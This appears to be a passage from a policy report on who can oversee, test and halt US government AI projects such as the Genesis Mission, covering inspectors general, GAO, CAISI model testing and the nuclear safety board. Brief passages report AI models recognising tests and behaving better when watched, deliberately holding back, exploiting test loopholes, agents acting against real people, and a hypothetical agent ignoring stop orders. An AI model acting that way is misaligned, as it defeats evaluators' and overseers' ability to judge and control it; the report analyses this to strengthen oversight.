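Congress may also be able to make firing commissioners less useful to a President. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present for a commission to act, or requiring more than a bare majority for decisions. Suppose a law barred a government laboratory from starting a large training run until four of five commissioners approved it. If two objected, the President could fire them, but the Senate would still have to confirm at least one replacement before the commission could approve the run. If the Senate failed to act, the laboratory would have to keep waiting.

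## Access: who may see secret work

Reviewers need access to the project as well as protection from dismissal. A top secret clearance may not be enough for a government auditor to examine an AI agent that the Pentagon uses to plan operations. The auditor may still have to deal with classification rules, the need-to-know rule, the controls of a special access programme and the developer's trade secret protections.

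### Classification, need to know and trade secrets

Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, sets the basic rules. Officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much its release could damage national security. Anyone who wants to see it needs a clearance at that level and must sign a secrecy agreement. Nuclear weapons information is classified under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. An outside AI specialist may wait months for a clearance, and the agency may replace the model under review in that time.

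A clearance makes someone eligible to see secret work, but an official must also decide that the person needs the information for a particular job. This rule limits the damage that one spy or careless employee can do, and it makes sense for the weights of a frontier model. But the official who decides may belong to the project under review.

Special access programmes add further controls, usually including a list of approved people. Intelligence agencies call their versions controlled access programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community*, some of these are unacknowledged, meaning that only people with access know they exist.

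Officials can refuse access to a reviewer who has a security clearance, as a Pentagon directive from Obama's presidency shows. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs* quotes the directive's conditions for letting staff of GAO, Congress's auditor, into special access programmes. Staff needed both the right clearance and the agreement of the director of the Pentagon's central office for these programmes, who first had to consult senior members of a defence or intelligence committee.

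The last barrier is commercial. The military usually licenses commercial software on much the same terms as other customers, so the Pentagon may not have the model's training data or weights to show anyone. It is also a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority. An authorised reviewer can still read those secrets, but the law makes officials cautious and limits what the reviewer can publish. The auditor in the example might learn how officers use the agent without learning how the company trained it.

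### Congressional committees

Congress can investigate because it needs information to make laws, and its committees can issue subpoenas. Members do not need security clearances, but their staff do.

Several congressional committees share oversight. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programme, the intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies, and the House science committee oversees civilian research at the national laboratories. The appropriations committees decide how much money these agencies and laboratories get. One department's AI work can therefore be divided between committees. For example, the Institute for Progress reports that the 2025 budget law funded the Energy Department's civilian AI and also provided $115 million for AI in its nuclear weapons agency.

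By law, intelligence agencies must keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The U.S. Code also requires annual reports to Congress on special access programmes. But the Secretary of War can limit the most sensitive reports to the leaders of the defence committees, who may be unable to discuss them with their experts. The head of an intelligence agency can also make some transfers out of a controlled access programme before telling Congress, if there is an urgent counterintelligence problem or a reorganisation (U.S. Code).

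The executive can also claim executive privilege or answer slowly. If an official defies a subpoena, Congress can vote to hold him in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticised its "ad-hoc" AI strategy.

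Committees also depend heavily on reports that agencies write about themselves. Congress required 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says AI now helps to write them and has greatly reduced the time they take (Fortune, 2026). His organisation includes the Pentagon's AI office, so Congress could receive an AI-drafted report on that office's own programmes.

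A committee can publish its own findings if they are unclassified. For classified findings, the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2017) describes a procedure that lets Congress publish over the President's objection. The President has five days to object formally, and the full chamber may then decide whether to publish. As of 2017, neither chamber appeared to have used the procedure.

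The House science committee's hearing in December 2025 is the closest a committee has come to auditing the Genesis Mission in public. Members questioned the Mission's director, Darío Gil, who talked about the need for more students trained in both physical science and computing. Zhang reported that Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the energy subcommittee, welcomed the Mission but said that cuts to grants, staff and the department's science budget would hurt it. The hearing provided useful scrutiny of the Mission's resources but did not involve testing any of its models.

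Committees usually ask an auditor to do the detailed work. On 20 November 2026, members of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the Energy Department's acting inspector general to investigate Project Velocity, which had revised 46 operating directives for the department's laboratories and nuclear sites and cancelled four. They wanted to know what safety assessments had justified the changes and whether contractors had drafted any of the new rules. The directives apply to the laboratories that build many of the Genesis models, though they are not specifically about AI.

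### The Government Accountability Office

The President nominates the Comptroller General, who heads GAO for a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. In November 2026, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee considered Eric Ueland for the post (*Nominations*, 2026).

GAO has a legal right to agency records and can go to court if an agency withholds them. The main exception is foreign intelligence records. GAO's *Central Intelligence Agency* (2001) acknowledges that auditors could not compel the CIA to provide these records, and that in practice their work depended on how far the agency cooperated.

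The intelligence agencies resisted GAO for years, although GAO had auditors with clearances at the NSA as early as 1973, according to a Senate statement in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists. In 2010 Congress compromised by telling the Director of National Intelligence to write the rules for GAO's access, which let the head of the agencies under audit decide much of what auditors could see. McClanahan (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that the resulting directive was a reluctant acceptance that GAO had some authority. The Pentagon had already told its intelligence agencies not to refuse GAO "categorically", but it still required auditors to show a need to know (Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence*).

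GAO sends its findings to Congress and publishes most of them. In October 2026 it published *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of how the Pentagon carries out "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the audit in 2024. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. The auditors could not check this figure against an inventory because the Pentagon, unlike other agencies, is exempt from submitting one (GAO).

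GAO asked ten parts of the department about one use of AI each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. Ten selected cases cannot show how common these problems are among all 378.

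Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon's Responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The AI office above it had stopped reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary in August 2025, when the department moved it under Michael. GAO recommended that the AI office address the staff shortage and set clear roles and a meeting schedule for the group that discusses Responsible AI problems. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations, including one to set a timeline for defining the department's AI workforce. As of September 2025, the Pentagon had sent GAO nothing new on that recommendation since a plan in August 2024.

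### Inspectors general

The law gives inspectors general access to whatever staff and materials they decide they need, as the DoD Office of Inspector General states in *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), its notice to the officials it will question. Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from companies. The Secretary of War may stop an audit that involves intelligence or operational plans, but must give Congress the reasons.

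The agency's leaders receive the findings first, and Congress gets a summary twice a year, but the public may see very little. In February 2026 the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images, finished a joint evaluation of Maven. The full report is classified, and the DoD Office of Inspector General offers no redacted version.

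The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) publicly summarizes a review of how well NGA had integrated Maven into its work and supplied it to the military. The inspectors found "significant progress" but no formal process for deciding which capabilities to develop or maintain first, and they recommended that NGA create one. The summary contains no information on how often Maven misidentifies objects.

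The inspectors issued the report on 10 February, 18 days before the strike on the school in Minab. NGA runs only part of Maven, and AI's role in the strike is still unclear, so it would be unfair to say that they missed the fault behind it. But they had set out to judge how well the agency was adopting the system, and a favourable answer to that question is weak evidence that commanders could safely rely on it.

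In an earlier evaluation, the Pentagon's inspectors planned to examine both the AI office's policies and the AI products it bought or developed. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024), they found that the office had not finished its implementation plan or its main AI policies. One directive, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. The inspectors then limited the evaluation to the plan and policies and said they would consider evaluating the products later. In June 2026 they began checking whether the department had carried out their recommendations.

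An audit can also leave out secret work because of who pays for it. For the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024), auditors checked whether the Energy Department's intelligence office had met 13 legal requirements on AI. The office had met one, and 11 of the others depended on action by the Director of National Intelligence. The audit excluded AI that the national laboratories build for other intelligence agencies with those agencies' money. If the CIA had paid a laboratory to develop a dangerous model, this audit would not have covered it, even though the laboratory belonged to the Energy Department.

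### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those for Energy and Defense. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, an Associated Press story carried by AM 920 The Answer, reports that only two cabinet departments kept theirs. Lawyers for eight inspectors general who sued said the law required the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and that he gave neither.

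That September, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general (Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025)). She reasoned that keeping them from their duties for 30 days did not cause irreparable harm (Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025)). They had also asked for back pay, but Reyes put the case on hold, according to Spector. The notice rule gives Congress time to object to a dismissal, but this ruling suggests that a President who ignores the rule may still get the dismissal he wants.

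Both offices still publish critical work, and the DoD office does not seem afraid to criticise the Secretary. In December 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) reported that Hegseth had used the Signal messaging app, on a personal phone and an unapproved network, to send information about American air strikes two to four hours before they took place.

The Energy Department still had no permanent inspector general in November 2026, and Sarah Nelson, an assistant inspector general, was doing the job. Under her, the office issued 27 audit and inspection reports in the six months to March 2026, more than in the same period a year earlier, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The dismissals have not stopped the work. But an acting head may find it harder to begin a long investigation of a programme the President favours, and outsiders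 would probably never hear about an audit she decided not to start.

### What staff may disclose

Reviewers who lack access may depend on an insider to tell them what is happening. The Whistleblower Protection Act forbids agencies to retaliate against most civil servants who report what they reasonably believe is a broken law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, an abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

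The danger test is hard to meet when the risk is uncertain. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. An engineer can address all three after finding a crack in a reactor vessel, but one who thinks there is a 1% chance that the next training run will produce an uncontrollable model can show only that the harm would be serious, not when or how it would happen, and colleagues may reasonably dispute the 1%. This engineer could not easily report a broken rule instead, because the government has few binding safety rules for training a model.

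Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would cover the second engineer. It would also protect more people who raise false alarms, but this matters less if the law limits who may receive the report. Currently, who may receive it depends on the person's employer and whether the information is classified.

| Who is reporting | Unclassified information | Classified information |
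|---|---|---|
| Most civil servants | Almost anyone, including the press, unless another law forbids it | An inspector general or another authorised official; Congress in some cases |
| Contractors' employees outside the intelligence agencies | Congress, an inspector general, GAO, contract officials, law enforcement, a court or the employer's own investigators | The same people, but only if they are authorised to receive it |
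| Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies | Supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general and the intelligence committees | The same people, through secure channels |

Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, so many of the people building Genesis models come under the second row. That law does not protect them if they go to a newspaper, even with unclassified information. The U.S. Code prohibits secrecy agreements for contractors on intelligence work from forbidding disclosures to Congress. But someone who has worked only on secret projects may not know which members or staff are cleared to hear about them, and a mistake could lead to prosecution.

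Official channels also take time. The Energy Department's inspector general closed 43 whistleblower matters in the six months to March 2026, 42 of them by letter, and confirmed one case of retaliation. For urgent warnings from a national AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a system modeled on CRITIC, which sends the President and other senior officials intelligence about imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. For less urgent disagreements, she wants a channel that has to resolve complaints instead of just recording them, with representatives who speak for employees so they can remain anonymous.

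### Whether the existing reviewers are enough

A defender of the present system could point out that a government project already has more official reviewers than any private AI company, and that they regularly find serious problems. The Energy Department's inspector general questioned $247 million of costs in the same six months. The inspector general's office had warned in December 2025 that the department had no overall framework for governing AI (MeriTalk). At the Pentagon, the inspector general found that the AI office had not applied several required controls to Advana, a platform that collects data from 437 systems (MeriTalk).

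These findings concern waste, broken rules and missing plans. None of the three kinds of reviewer appears to have said publicly that a government AI model was too dangerous to train or use. One may have said so in a classified report, but their published objectives suggest that they have been asking other questions. For example, the Pentagon and NSA inspectors general announced an evaluation that would compare the NSA's use of AI in its interception work with existing guidance, according to Defense Daily's *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML*.

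Auditors normally need a standard to compare a programme with, and if nobody has written one, they report that it is missing. President Trump's memorandum on national security AI sets no pass mark for controllability, so an auditor could show that an agency had never tested a model's controllability, but would struggle to show that the model had failed.

These bodies could hire people who know how to judge a model, but they would have to compete for scarce experts. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some agency officials said they had trouble finding technical experts even to assess contractors' proposals. GAO already employs scientists and engineers, and its *AI Strategy* (2026) includes a plan for an "AI-ready" workforce, though the strategy is mostly about GAO's own use of AI. Congress could also create a special inspector general for AI with the right staff from the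 start. Hastings-Woodhouse does not think ordinary government auditing would be enough for an AGI project. She proposes specialised internal auditors and a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

New staff would also need access to the models themselves, which Congress did not have in mind when it wrote these laws. A right to records lets an auditor read the results of tests the project chose to run. To find a danger the project missed, the auditor's specialists might need to run the model themselves for weeks, on secure computers and with its safeguards switched off. An agency could hand over every document and still argue that the law did not entitle auditors to do that. Congress could settle the point by giving GAO and inspectors general an explicit right to test models, and by requiring agencies to obtain the same right from suppliers in their contracts.

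## Competence: who in government can test a frontier model

An auditor allowed to run a model for weeks would still need to know how to test it. The US government's best-known testers work at CAISI, in the Energy Department's laboratories and at the NSA. The laboratories and the NSA belong to departments with large AI projects of their own, and CAISI's parent agency has joined the Genesis Mission.

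### What a test requires

A tester first needs the model, preferably on machines that the developer does not control. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared Chinese and American models. CAISI downloaded the public Chinese weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It had to reach the American models through cloud services, so it relied on the companies to supply the version they claimed.

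The tester must also choose which safeguards to leave on. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters to block them. CAISI tested the American models without the filters to measure what they could do, then with the filters to measure how well the protection worked. It left the trained refusals in place both times. Someone who stole the weights could remove those refusals too, so testing what a thief could do requires a model without them. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI.

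Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt supplied by the model's developer. Difficult tests also need a lot of computing power. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, could use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt, and it completed the attack once in ten attempts. A tester with enough computing power for only two attempts would probably have concluded that the model couldn't do it.

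Some questions need specialists. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 recorded how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Only someone who knows the biology can judge whether the answers would help a person make a weapon. For nuclear weapons, the specialist also needs clearance to know how the weapons work. CAISI is still working out how to measure how much a model improves what people can do ("uplift"). In November, it opened a draft guide for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A thorough uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't, so it needs volunteers and often months of work.

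CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release. The joint British and American team published its first findings on Kimi K3 after a week, but the way the model was hosted limited the team to a few cyber tests. Both results came too late to affect the decision to release either model. A reviewer of a government project would need to finish before the agency relied on the model, and preferably before the agency gave it access to anything important.

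The test site must also be secure, as UK AISI learned when agents in one of its exercises acted against real people and organisations. In October, NIST's CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises testers to expect agents to often find and exploit badly configured systems. Testers should restrict agents to approved network connections and be able to shut them down quickly. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for industry, but a national laboratory that trains agents could follow them too.

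### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and renamed it CAISI, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). No statute sets out its duties, so a later Secretary could change them again.

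CAISI has about $15 million this year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. That is as much as the largest Genesis awards pay a single project over three years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. IFP considers CAISI's budget too small for its tasks. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, thinks the agency probably needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

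CAISI's widely respected staff include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. But the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's leader in April 2026. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A specialist with better-paid offers elsewhere might reasonably hesitate to join CAISI.

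CAISI gets most of its access to unreleased American models through voluntary agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release but did not require anyone to publish the results. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the May agreements allow testing in classified settings.

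CAISI has competent testers, but it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and neither companies nor agencies have to act on its findings. In 2026 the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls. The officials who made the decision did not have to consult CAISI, which had apparently tested one of the models only days earlier. Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence and that the decision came out of a struggle among the President's advisers.

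The evaluation of GLM-5.2 shows what CAISI can do. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the model in June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download it. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. The table gives some of the scores, which were measured with the American models' external filters switched off.

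| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in a different programming language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
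| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

Z.ai had placed its model, GLM-5.2, roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI checked this with PortBench, its own unpublished test, which developers could not have trained their models to pass. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI also found a gap in the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack. Z.ai had published no results on safeguards, and a reviewer who relied on its account would have missed both findings.

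The science scores are so close that GPQA Diamond does little to show which of these models is the most capable. Testers have to keep writing harder tests as models improve, which is expensive for an organisation of CAISI's size.

The administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments. Senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible and work alongside the NSA (Budd 2026). CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the ban was either incomplete or short-lived. Both reports covered Chinese models and included American ones only for comparison.

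It is unclear whether CAISI has tested a model that the government built. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, describes its work as testing "commercial SI systems" and leading unclassified evaluations. CAISI also works with the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on evaluations, so they could ask it to examine their own models, but they don't have to. CAISI's role is clearer when the government buys AI, because it has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI tools during procurement, according to NIST's list of announcements.

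CAISI is not entirely detached from government projects either. In August 2026 NIST joined the Genesis Mission through an agreement with the Energy Department's Office of Science. One of NIST's contributions is a project that aims to use AI to increase drone production capacity tenfold in two years. CAISI does not run that project, but NIST's director now has a stake in the Mission's success. CAISI is also charged with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. This promotional duty matters less for a scientific model than for a commercial one, but it is awkward for a safety tester.

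### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, President Trump's order on early access to advanced models, gave the leading role to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. They had 60 days to design a voluntary framework and had to consult NIST and several White House officials, including Kratsios. The order does not name CAISI (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

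Under the framework, a developer can first ask the government whether an unfinished model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides using a classified set of tests, after consulting other officials. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Finally, the developer and the government choose those partners together.

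The order gives "the Federal Government" access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. It doesn't list the agencies that may use this access. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days, and that the White House dropped that version after companies complained of overregulation. The order also bars using the section to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

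Whether the framework covers a model depends only on the model's cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside the framework. The Congressional Research Service also warns that a major developer might decline to take part, or that the review might be too short to identify a risk.

In August, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official gave no immediate details of what the finalized tests would measure or how the government would report the results. CBS News found that the framework was still secret in September, so outsiders can't tell whether 30 days is enough for the tests.

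The June order does not mention models that the government develops itself. Its classified tests are for "AI models" in general, so the NSA could probably run them on a national laboratory's model and declare it covered. But that designation would have no further effect, because the rest of the section concerns developers who choose to share a model before releasing it to partners. A laboratory that kept its model in-house would have no such release, and neither would a company that built a model only for one intelligence agency. The President could order his own departments to submit their models without a new law and, unlike with private companies, without their consent, but the order does not do this.

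### The national laboratories and the National Security Agency

The Energy Department has resources that CAISI lacks. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee says the department's Office of Science has some of the country's best AI expertise and funds classified AI research. The department also runs Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, three of the world's fastest supercomputers. A tester with time on one of them could run a large model thousands of times without sending anything to a commercial cloud.

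The Department of Energy's weapons laboratories employ people who know how to design nuclear weapons. To find out whether a model could help someone build one, a tester has to recognise which of the model's answers are both correct and secret. Almost nobody outside the weapons programme can do that legally. President Biden's 2024 memorandum therefore assigned the department to test models for nuclear risks.

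The NSA has comparable strengths in hacking. Its staff study how to break into and defend computer systems, and can compare a model's attacks with methods the public has never seen. The agency's AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, helped write the October guidance. The NSA is also helping to write the military's testing methods under NSPM-11.

These skills are real, but neither the laboratories nor the NSA has published much about the frontier models they have tested, so it is hard to judge how well they test them. A good hacker also isn't necessarily good at finding out whether a model is deceiving its testers. That takes experience with how developers train language models and how the models behave under pressure, which people have mostly gained at AI companies, a few non-profits and institutes such as CAISI.

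The NSA is in an especially awkward position because it breaks into foreign networks, so a high hacking score that indicates a model is dangerous also makes the model valuable to the agency. Its testers may report the score accurately and still be the wrong people to decide whether the agency should have the model.

### Borrowed testers or a separate staff

A reviewer of a secret government project could borrow specialists from the laboratories and the NSA or employ its own. Borrowing is quicker and cheaper because the specialists already have clearances, secure rooms and suitable computers. Only a few dozen people in the country may be able to judge some of the questions. If a new agency hired them permanently, the weapons programme would lose them, and they might lose touch with the work that made them expert. In the 1950s, congressional staff raised a similar worry about a separate nuclear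 regulator.

Testers borrowed from a national laboratory can have a conflict of interest because they go back to it after the review. A physicist from Oak Ridge who spends three months reviewing a Genesis model will return to a laboratory that depends on Genesis money, and may later need a grant or promotion from someone whose model she criticised. The reviewing body could choose testers from a laboratory that did not build the model. That would help with personal loyalties, but an institutional conflict would remain because all 17 laboratories belong to the Department of Energy and the Genesis Mission draws on all of them.

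A separate staff has fewer such ties and can build experience from one project to the next, but it costs much more. At $15 million a year, CAISI could not hire full teams in biology, cyber and nuclear weapons and still pay for computing. Moving testers to a richer department does not solve the problem either. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State departments, partly because the Commerce Department's duty to promote growth may conflict with safety. A move to Energy would give CAISI supercomputers and might make it a better tester of OpenAI's models, but it would also put CAISI under the Secretary who runs Genesis.

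A small permanent staff that borrows specialists for particular tasks would probably work better. The staff would choose the tests, run the model, keep the raw results and write the report. A weapons designer could write the questions and the marking scheme before seeing the model, and a second specialist could mark the answers without knowing which model produced them. The sponsor's experts would then supply knowledge but not decide whether the model passed. CAISI's interagency group already brings specialists together in roughly this way for commercial models.

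Borrowing experts works only if the permanent staff are skilled enough to notice when an expert has set an easy test. If the staff only organise meetings and collect reports, the sponsor's own people will in effect be reviewing the project.

### Why a pass is weaker evidence than it looks

Recent AI models often recognise tests and may behave better in them than in real use, which is a problem for even skilled testers. Inspectors of reactors and aircraft do not face this problem, because the machines they inspect behave the same way whether or not an inspector is present.

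Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would do something dangerous in real use. If the test catches nine out of ten dangerous models and never fails a safe one, a pass reduces that chance to about 1%. But if most dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only three in ten, a pass only reduces the chance to about 7%. A failure is strong evidence of danger in both cases, because we have assumed that safe models never fail.

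Tests of ability have a related weakness. A low score may mean that a model can't do something, that the tester used a poor prompt or too little computing power, or that the model deliberately held back. Scores can also be too high because models sometimes exploit loopholes in the test, a problem CAISI has discussed on its research blog. Results also vary with the set-up. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment with the British institute two weeks later.

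Testers can make exercises more realistic by building them from records of real use. They can also restart a model partway through a recorded episode with altered evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. For a classified project, both methods depend on the sponsor's logs. Without those logs, a tester would have to invent an intelligence analyst's working day, and the model might well detect that it was artificial.

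## Authority: who could order a government project to stop

A tester who finds a dangerous fault in a government's model still needs someone to act on it. Suppose a national laboratory is about to let an AI agent run experiments, and a tester reports that the agent sometimes ignores orders to stop. The laboratory's director, the Energy Secretary and the President could all call off the experiments, but each wants the project to succeed. Others outside the Energy Department have weaker powers, or strong ones that rarely apply to AI.

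### From advice to a halt

| Power | A body that has it | What the sponsor must do | Could the body use it on the laboratory's agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Secretary of Energy Advisory Board | Nothing | Yes, if the Secretary wants advice |
| Demand an answer | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) | Reply in writing, with reasons | Only if the agent affects safety at a defence nuclear facility |
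| Publish | GAO | Nothing, though silence may be embarrassing | Yes, for unclassified findings |
| Withhold money | Congress | Stop spending federal money on the work | Yes, by passing a law |
| Refuse a licence | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Wait for approval | Not at a site that the department regulates itself |
| Order a halt | A federal court | Stop | Only if the work breaks a law and someone has the right to sue |

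The Energy Secretary's advisory board has the least power. In July 2026 the department appointed 20 members from fields including research, energy finance, AI and cybersecurity (Edwards, 2026, *DOE Names New Members to Secretary of Energy Advisory Board*). Some of them may understand the agent's fault very well, but the Secretary can continue the project against their advice.

The people with the most power to stop a project don't always know the most about it. A judge can order a stop but sees only the evidence that the two sides bring to court. Inspectors from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) work inside the plants it oversees, but the board can't order a stop.

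### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is the closest thing the United States has to an outside reviewer of the government's own dangerous technology. During the Cold War, the government shielded nuclear weapons production from independent oversight so it could make as many weapons as possible. Workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). The weapons plants still had no independent oversight after the Atomic Energy Commission ended, because they stayed with the agency that ran them. Congress created the board in September 1988, after pressure from workers and local people and revelations of reckless operations.

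The President appoints the five members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board with the Senate's consent, and at most three may belong to the same party. The board's founding law, as amended (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2020), requires members to be respected experts in nuclear safety. They cannot work for the Energy Department or its contractors, or have significant financial ties to either. Members serve five-year terms, and the board may employ up to 130 people. The House's defence bill for the coming year would authorise up to $45 million for the board (Exchange Monitor, *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*), three times what CAISI has for testing every frontier model.

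On paper, the board has extensive access rights, and no tester of government AI has comparable ones. The Energy Secretary must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, staff and information the board considers necessary. The Secretary may refuse access only to people who lack the right clearance or don't need the information for their duties. The board can also issue subpoenas and set reporting requirements that bind the Secretary. It keeps resident inspectors at five sites, and the department typically gives it more than 3,000 documents a year, according to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026).

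It has no authority to stop the work, however. The board reviews the design of each new defence nuclear facility before construction begins, but the law adds that nothing it does, or fails to do, "may not delay or prevent" the Secretary from building it. Its main power is to make a formal recommendation that the Secretary has to answer. The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the procedure:

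1. The board sends the Secretary a draft, and he has 30 days to comment.
2. The board sends him the final version and publishes it, apart from any classified parts. The public has 30 days to comment.
3. Within 45 days of publication, or 90 if the board allows it, the Secretary states in writing whether he accepts or rejects the recommendation, in whole or in part.
4. If he rejects any of it, the board either reaffirms it or revises it. He then has 30 days to make a final decision, which he must publish and explain to six committees of Congress.
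5. If he accepts it, he normally has 90 days to write a plan and a further year to carry it out. He must tell Congress if the work will take longer, or if he decides that it would cost too much or interfere with the supply of weapons.

If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it also sends its recommendation to the President, who makes the decision. Congress receives both the recommendation and the President's reasons. This process is faster, but the decision is still made by the head of the government that wants the weapons.

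The ordinary procedure suits buildings that last for decades. A refusal can take three and a half months even without an extension, and a laboratory could train, use and replace an AI model in that time.

### Advice that the department took, and advice that it refused

Some recommendations have changed how the whole department works. On 11 October 1995 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1995) unanimously approved Recommendation 95-2, on safety management. The Department of Energy (1996) accepted most of it but refused to use its startup-readiness procedure for high-hazard nuclear plants as a model for all the activities the board had in mind, because the procedure might not suit some of them.

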